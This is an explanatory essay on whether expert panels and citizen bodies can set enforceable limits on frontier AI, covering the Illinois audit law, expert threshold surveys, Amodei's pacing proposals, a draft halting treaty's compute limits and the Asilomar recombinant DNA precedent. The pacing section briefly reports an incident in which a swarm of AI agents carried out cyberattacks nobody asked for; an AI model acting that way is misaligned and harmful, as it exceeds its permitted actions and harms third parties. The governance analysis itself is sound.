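# Whether expert panels and deliberative bodies can set binding limits on advanced AI development

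## How expert agreement becomes an enforceable rule

Limits on advanced AI development are rules about which AI models companies may train, study or release, and on what terms. Scientists, AI companies and governments have all proposed that groups of experts or ordinary citizens should help set them. The members of such a group can agree unanimously and still bind nobody, because the power to enforce a rule has to come from somewhere else.

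An expert panel is a group chosen for specialist knowledge and asked to assess a risk or recommend a rule. A deliberative body is a group, often of citizens drawn by lot, that hears evidence, discusses it and makes a joint recommendation. A binding limit is a rule on what people may build or study that someone has the authority to enforce, with a consequence for breaking it. Most proposals for AI concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. General capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

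Panels also differ in how much control they have over the final decision. If a panel only advises, the minister, agency or company may ignore its opinion. If its review is compulsory, the decision-maker must obtain the panel's opinion before acting, but may go ahead even if that opinion is unfavourable. If the panel itself grants or refuses permission, the work cannot lawfully start when it refuses. A statutory body, whose existence and powers are set out in an act of the legislature, can have any of these roles, so its statutory status is little guide to how much it can stop.

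### Four sources of force

A panel's recommendation can gain force through a statute, a funding condition, a contract or reputation, and each affects different people. A statute binds everyone in its jurisdiction, whether or not they consent, but no one outside it. A funding condition binds only those who accept the funder's money, which they can lose if they break the condition, so it does not apply to a company that pays for its own research. A contract binds the parties who signed it, and they can agree to change it.

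Reputation is the least binding of the four. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Fear of ruin does discipline auditors, but it evidently didn't stop Andersen from approving the books, and it works only where outsiders eventually learn what happened.

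### The six steps

Getting from agreement to an enforced rule takes six steps.

1. A finding. The panel concludes that some activity is dangerous enough to limit, or that some safeguard is worth requiring. This fails when the evidence is thin, or when the wording is so loose that each member can read their own view into it.
2. A defined line. Somebody turns the finding into a test that two strangers would apply in the same way, such as a number, a date or a list of experiments. The line can be too vague to apply, or perfectly precise about the wrong quantity.
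3. Legal authority. A legislature, agency or funder adopts the line under a power it actually has. Often nobody with such a power takes it up, or the power doesn't reach the people doing the work.
4. Detection. Someone other than the developer can find out whether the developer has crossed the line. This fails when outsiders can't get in, or get in and have no reliable way to measure what they came to measure.
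5. A penalty. Crossing the line costs something. If the cost is lower than the gain, the penalty is a fee, and if the only official who can impose it chooses not to, it is nothing.
6. Revision. Someone has the job of moving the line as evidence changes. A line that is too hard to move outlives its reasons, while one that is too easy to move gives way as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Outside audits of AI models

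In April and May 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one specialists replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports that 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should commission third-party audits of their models. The average response was 1.8 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

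The survey result is now dated, and it was weak evidence even at the time. The researchers chose people for their expertise and availability, and respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the questionnaire. On average, they agreed with all fifty statements. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and that people would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. Support was also weaker where a statement involved the government. Notifying a state actor before deployment averaged 0.9, among the five lowest scores.

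The same paper sketches how a practice might become law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standard-setting bodies adopt them, and legislators codify the standards. It predicts that these stages will overlap. In the United States, legislation came before the standards. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A month earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, pointed out that third-party audits rely on methodologies "that do not yet exist". It described OpenAI's list of obligations as a sequence with unstated prerequisites, a description that fits the audit problem generally.

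By December 2026, then, the country had a finding, one state statute that had not yet taken full effect, and large gaps elsewhere.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and requires audits of developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act sets no limit of its own on how dangerous a model may be. Each company writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act makes those company limits enforceable by requiring the company to follow its framework, and an auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with this and the Act's other requirements.

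The Illinois audit also differs from the one the experts endorsed. GovAI's *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the full statement, which was that labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". The Illinois audit happens once a year, examines the company's compliance and gives the auditor no power to hold back a release. It isn't a compulsory review before a decision, in the terms set out above, because no release has to wait for it. It looks more like another item in the survey, outside audits of a lab's governance structures, which ranked 31st of the fifty by average agreement.

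Illinois has made audits a legal duty, but only from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no such duty. In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license independent verification organisations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. A top executive at OpenAI, which the bill would regulate, endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The bill went to committee on 23 July, however, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it still pending there. By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's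 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The national arrangement in December was a voluntary White House accord, under which six companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the month but set no date for finishing the audits, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

Detection is probably the weakest step. The Illinois rules on auditor independence are reasonably tight. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor also gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer chooses the auditor, and can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking copies or notes. There may also be few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins warn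 that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

Other states have begun to address that shortage. California has passed one law to convene working groups on standards for AI auditors and another to create a registry and bar anyone unregistered from offering an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. These measures are sensible, but they also show that this work is at an early stage. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

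In Illinois a company's first violation can cost it at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit duty. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers and seems unlikely to change their decisions about major releases. The federal bill is much harsher, with a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, which would be $365 million over a year for one violation.

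Revising the 10²⁶ figure takes an amendment because it is in the Illinois statute's definitions. The bill's engrossed text requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029 and recommend updates, but the agency can't change the figure itself. Better drafting wouldn't remove the problem of timing, which Singer and colleagues describe as an evidence dilemma: a rule written too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, and a rule written too late leaves people exposed in the meantime. They prefer to make companies disclose more now and use the evidence to write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that mandated transparency is the right start for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. Both may well be right about the starting point, but someone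 would still have to use the disclosed evidence to write a limit.

### Where experts would draw the line

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and experts agree less on what it should be than the 98% figure suggests. In September and October 2024, GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy group surveyed experts on thresholds for advanced AI, which are points fixed in advance above which a developer must take extra precautions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 invited experts on 98 statements, using the same scale from −2 to 2. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

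The experts agreed almost unanimously that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56) and that government authorities should be able to enforce it (1.46). They were almost as sure that conflicts of interest can distort how thresholds are set (1.54), which helps explain their answers about who should set them.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
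| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

These answers fit an arrangement in which a panel sets the limits and a state enforces them. The respondents rejected control by companies much more firmly than control by governments. They wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) more than from the general public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

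The sharpest split was over training compute, the measure Illinois uses to decide which models its law covers. The statement that some thresholds should be based on compute averaged only 0.28, and answers to it varied more than answers to any other statement. Supporters in the consultation said that compute is quantifiable and gives an early proxy for capability, before a model is deployed. Critics replied that it is a poor proxy for risk, and that more efficient training methods quickly make any fixed number obsolete. The experts agreed (1.20) that compute shouldn't by itself determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, though many accepted using it to select models for closer inspection (0.68).

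Private-sector respondents were less supportive than others of using compute to select models for scrutiny (an average of −0.17 against 0.79). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, defined by what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate (0.50 against 1.33). In the 2023 survey, people from AGI labs had agreed with the proposed practices more than academics or civil society did. The two samples aren't comparable, so the difference may not reflect a change in industry opinion. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies find a practice easier to endorse before it involves outside inspection.

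The experts agreed that if a model crosses a red line, which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, the company should pause development and deployment until the model is back under it (1.27). If a model exceeds a risk threshold, which depends on estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is, they wanted further scrutiny before deployment (1.49). But their average response was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, mainly because they didn't trust current methods of estimating the risk. The researchers didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged respondents to assume that they are.

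## The argument for limiting AI research instead of halting it

Proposals to control advanced AI can bound research or halt it. Bounding lets research continue within revisable limits, while halting stops a line of research altogether, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Most real proposals mix the two. For example, a regulator with the power to block a release can halt that release, and the most detailed draft treaty for halting AI would not restrict small training runs. The main difference is whether research goes ahead by default unless somebody with authority stops it, or stays stopped until somebody with authority lets it resume.

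### Review boards for dangerous research

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner proposed a board with veto power over dangerous research. As *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the plan, a law would require scientific projects in dangerous areas to go before a federal board on catastrophic risk, and a project could not proceed if the board found that it posed an undue risk to human survival. Posner wrote, however, that dedicated efforts to address AI risk could wait while people gathered more information.

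Later writers applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Roman Yampolskiy suggested review boards modeled on those that vet university research on human subjects, with measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to complete bans. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it.

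University review boards in the United States get much of their authority from conditions on federal research money, so a similar system for AI would not cover most frontier AI companies, but Posner's statute would.

The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that government should leave AGI development unregulated and fund research into safe AGI instead. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, raised an objection that has held up better. He argued that there is no clear division between AGI and narrower AI, and that attempts to establish one had failed, so a board set up to review AGI projects would struggle to say which projects it covered. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation, because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but they left open which form of regulation would work.

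### What Amodei would limit, and who would decide

The best-known case for limiting AI research in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would itself be bound by the limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he argued that disclosure rules had been the right policy while the dangers were vague, but that binding rules were now due. He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as his model.

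Under the June plan, every model above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified outside party. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government would use the results to decide whether to block the model's deployment. Amodei would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

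This plan mainly limits deployment. A company could apparently still train a model of any size and use it internally. This leaves a gap in the plan's coverage of the fourth risk, because automated AI research happens inside the company and can begin before any release.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development itself. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Under pacing, as he defined it, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align their models, meaning to make them reliably act as intended,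 and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei's plan has three steps, each with a different decision-maker. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The plan does not say that the evaluators could stop anything, and when Amodei published the essay, it bound only Anthropic, which had volunteered.

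*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published at the end of November, came closer to proposing a rule. It outlined legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit on AI improving AI, and described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also adopted a version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

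Employees as well as executives are asking for this. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more tightly than Amodei does, as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition at least makes clear what a legislator would have to specify.

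### Four premises behind bounding

The argument for limiting AI research instead of halting it rests on four claims of unequal strength: AI continues to produce benefits, researchers keep working where others can observe them, fewer developers defy limits than would defy a halt, and someone can revise the limits.

The claim about benefits is true, but it is a weaker argument against a halt than it seems. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says that refusing to build it would deprive humanity of such gains or hand the technology to authoritarian states. But the main halting proposal, discussed below, would let people keep using existing models and building specialised systems for medicine or driving. A halt would give up the extra benefit from more capable general models, minus whatever harm those models do. That could still be enormous, but it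 justifies choosing limits over a halt only if the limits keep disaster unlikely. On that point, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that things will go well if everyone does their job and doesn't really argue for it.

A better argument for limits is that they allow more observation than a halt would. People who may lawfully continue their work have less reason to hide it, and the models they build are worth studying. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he writes, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

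Staying inside the system helps, though, only if evaluators can require companies to give them access. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, also published in September, reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He seems right. In terms of the six steps, embedded evaluators provide detection but no penalty.

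A halt would also make some monitoring simpler, because an inspector who found a prohibited training run wouldn't have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. But it would require closer surveillance of people, since enforcing a ban on research means finding out what researchers are working on.

The evidence from companies on defection is moderately encouraging. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has proposed a standards body for the industry, all backed the September plan, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But the plan required little of them. Anthropic's own 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law, which suggests that a company will do much less voluntarily than it wants the law to require while its rivals remain free to do nothing. Anthropic's incentives also suggest limits to its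 voluntary restraint. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

There is little sign that governments are more willing to cooperate with a mild proposal. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the September plan as fearmongering, and White reports that China has no plans to slow down. Lifland and colleagues argue that American limits would slow Chinese companies anyway, because those companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

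The remaining option is to revise the limit over time. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, Amodei found that a rigid list of requirements for future models very likely puts most of the compliance effort into things that matter little and misses some of the largest risks. An adjustable limit is clearly better than a fixed one, but revision only repairs mistakes that people can undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator who then discovers that the limit was too high can lower it for the next model but can do very little about the one already released.

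The people revising the limits may also not know enough about the risks. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says safe development depends on three things: progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when necessary. Limiting research depends especially on evaluating risk, because somebody has to judge each new model before it goes ahead, and the experts surveyed in 2024 distrusted the current methods.

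### The case for halting

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the first widely known call for a halt. The open letter made a modest request, that all AI labs pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

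No major lab paused, and no government forced one to. The letter also gave no way to measure whether an untrained system would be "more powerful" than GPT-4. Amodei's objection that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from is a fair answer to the idea of pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to the request for audited protocols. The United States still lacked settled methods for auditing frontier models three years later, so six months of work on them in 2023 would not have been wasted.

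In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter and the separate call that autumn for international red lines on AI, the Statement would stop a whole line of development with no end date.

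The following month, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, drafted a treaty with a similar demand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject licensing by a regulator, arguing that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If that is right, a licence cannot show that a superintelligent system is aligned, however independent the licensing panel is.

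Their other main objection is that no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a limit can't be placed just short of the dangerous point. They would therefore set it well below. They also want to stop before a dangerous system exists, because once one exists, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new ones.

These objections apply much more strongly to superintelligence than to the models that companies sell today. An evaluator can test whether a current model helps with a cyberattack and get a roughly correct answer. Amodei partly accepts this distinction. He writes that AI may soon be less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material, and that stricter measures may then be necessary, but he doesn't want to adopt them early. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody will reliably recognise when that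 happens.

The disagreement is also about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would fall back on limiting research and development, resuming it as slowly as possible without losing the race.

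Domestic limits might provide enough time if the work takes a year or two, but not if it takes decades. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so their draft starts from an agreement between the two countries.

### The draft agreement's numbers

The draft regulates new training runs by how much compute they use. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are prohibited. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is any further training after a model's initial training, including all new training of models that existed before the agreement.

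| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small new model | Below 10²² | Free |
| Larger new model | 5 × 10²³ | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | 5 × 10²³ | Prohibited, at five times the post-training cap |
| DeepSeek-R1, if someone trained it anew | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited, at four times the limit |

A new training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is fifty times the monitoring threshold and half the prohibition threshold. To get it approved, the developer's government would have to submit all the training code, give supervised access to all the data, and estimate the total compute. The run could use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing.

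DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeds the training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, its owners and users could keep running it and could train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, about 2.5% of the compute originally used to train it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. The compute threshold in the Illinois audit law, 10²⁶ FLOP, is a hundred times higher.

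To catch violations, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, a year for 5 × 10²³ and two years for 10²⁴. Real runs would take longer because chips rarely reach their rated speed. A violator willing to wait could therefore complete a medium-sized run in secret, but the model would probably be outdated by the time it was finished.

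That last point would hold only if training methods stopped improving. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling after about 15 months, and one that now takes 10²⁶ would fit after a little over four years. This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. These restrictions are the most drastic part of the plan, and the draft acknowledges that such bans are normally a bad idea. But the arithmetic supports them, because a fixed compute limit without a research ban only delays the models it is meant to prevent.

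The draft also gives experts temporary authority to change the limits. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under a Director-General, who could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. Keeping a change beyond 30 days would require approval from an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China and act by consensus.

Either country can veto an individual run in the monitored range, so disagreement there leads to caution. But if the Director-General lowers a threshold after a sudden advance and either government objects, the old, looser threshold returns on the thirty-first day. Experts can therefore tighten a limit quickly, but can't keep it in place over either government's objection. A division of the same body would also decide which restricted research may continue under supervision and which may not, subject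 to the same vetoes. Posner proposed a similar role for his board in 2004.

### Whether a halt also needs a panel

The most detailed plan for halting AI gives an expert body a central role. The Statement on Superintelligence does not include such a body, but would need one because of its two conditions.

"Broad scientific consensus" requires someone to choose the scientists, the question and the level of agreement. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nobody has said how far that figure would have to fall, or whether machine-learning researchers are the right people to ask. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum, a legislative vote or a citizens' assembly, which could easily produce different results. If no one has the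 authority to declare the conditions met, the prohibition either never ends or ends when a powerful government announces that there is a consensus.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, criticized the Statement along these lines when it appeared. He argued that its wording was too vague for any government to turn into policy. He also asked how anyone could show that superintelligence is safe without building it, and concluded that a ban would need an officially approved place to do so. He thought that in practice this would mean a consortium of governments with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which he considered a worse danger than the one the signatories feared.

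Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had already proposed such a consortium in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, alongside a years-long record of alignment successes. They respond to the concern about concentrated power by arguing that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. The comparison with the status quo is reasonable, but it doesn't explain who would check the consortium's power.

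Ball's point about proof is less decisive than it looks, because researchers could learn a good deal from weaker systems and from theory, and a panel could demand that evidence before allowing a more capable system. But the panel would then be approving systems one at a time, under supervision, against revisable criteria. Ending a halt this way amounts to limiting research, and it requires the same competent judges whose absence was the reason for halting.

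Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that supporters of halting AI progress and supporters of pacing it both promise more than they can deliver. He thinks stopping and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers the idea of pacing, but says that no one knows what it means or how to implement it, and that its supporters claim benefits that wouldn't materialise. He still expects governments to try it soon, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out the enforcement by then.

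## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference, the federal guidelines and the Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, known as recombinant DNA, into a living cell that would copy it. Nobody knew whether this could turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. Between 1974 and 1976 researchers halted part of the work and then resumed it within limits, which the US government attached to its research grants. People usually call the episode Asilomar, after the Californian conference centre where the researchers agreed on the outline of those limits in 1975. But the conference couldn't compel anyone, and the limits were binding only on government-funded research, except in a few places that passed their own laws.

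### The pause and the conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the spliced DNA might get into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, whose ordinary strains live in the human gut. Berg put off the work because he couldn't be certain his staff would be safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put working foreign genes into *E. coli*, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice.

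In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

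Scientists observed the pause, and *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for the US bioethics commission of the 1990s, reports no known violations. The request was easy to follow, however, because it covered a short list of experiments, lasted about seven months before the conference reviewed it, and came from many of the people best able to do the work, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique. There was also no product to sell yet.

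About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the research should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk and precautions for each, which would start strict and change as evidence came in. It listed some experiments as still too dangerous to attempt, including any that used DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or genes for toxins. Until national bodies wrote their own codes, the organisers could only "urge individual scientists" to use the proposals as a guide.

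Of the six steps, Asilomar produced a finding, a rough limit and a plan for revising it. NIH supplied the authority when its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met within a day of the conference's end and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

### How the guidelines matched containment to experiments

The committee spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

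Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each permitted experiment using *E. coli* had two ratings. The first, from P1 to P4, covered physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, P3 required lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside it, and P4 required an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs. The second, from EK1 to EK3, covered the bacterium itself. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain, K-12, which doesn't usually settle in the gut. EK2 was a weakened version, of which about one in 100 million bacteria was expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals.

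The riskiest common procedure was the "shotgun" experiment, in which a researcher broke up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the fragments without knowing what each one did. The required containment depended on where the DNA came from.

| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants that carry no known pathogen or toxin | P2 and EK1 |
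| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people or genes that would work in the human body. A researcher using chicken DNA needed P3 and EK2. If she first purified the fragment she wanted to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, she could drop one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A researcher using primate DNA had less choice because NIH had not certified any EK3 strain by January 1977. She needed a P4 laboratory, and there were very few.

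The guidelines prohibited six classes of experiment for the time being. These included inserting genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product. The committee could grant exceptions to the ten-litre rule.

This limit was defined clearly enough that two inspectors who disagreed about an experiment's danger could still agree on whether it needed a P3 laboratory and whether the laboratory met the standard.

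The committee advised the NIH director, who made the decisions. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that the committee's approval was not enough. Axel Ullrich had used a new carrier for inserting genes into bacteria to clone the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. The committee had provisionally approved the carrier, but the director had not yet certified it. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior and less safe. NIH certified the original carrier that July and, after an investigation, took no further action.

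### Grant money as a penalty

The 1976 guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors. According to Johnson's history for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), other federal agencies soon required the people they funded to comply as well. Later versions also covered any recombinant DNA work at an institution that received NIH support for such research, so a university scientist couldn't avoid them by finding a private donor. The guidelines did not cover companies that took no federal money. Most firms said they would comply, but NIH had no power to inspect or punish them.

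Even among grantees, outsiders uncovered many of the problems. A reporter at *Science* made the San Francisco violation public. At Harvard, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked about Charles Thomas's work, and NIH discovered that it had no safety agreement from him on file. NIH barred him from spending his grant on recombinant DNA, as The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977) reported, though he could still use it for other research. The restriction lasted five months, until investigators concluded that the problem was mostly paperwork and that his laboratory had followed the rules. NIH could evidently impose a serious penalty quickly, even on someone who turned out not to deserve it.

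The clearest deliberate violation came in 1980. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting genes into patients' cells. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's human subjects committee to review a plan for patients with sickle cell disease. More than a year later, before the committee had decided, he treated two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease. An Israeli committee had approved a version of his plan without recombinant genes, but he used them anyway and told the Israeli doctors afterwards. When he returned, he learned that UCLA's committee had rejected his proposal because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

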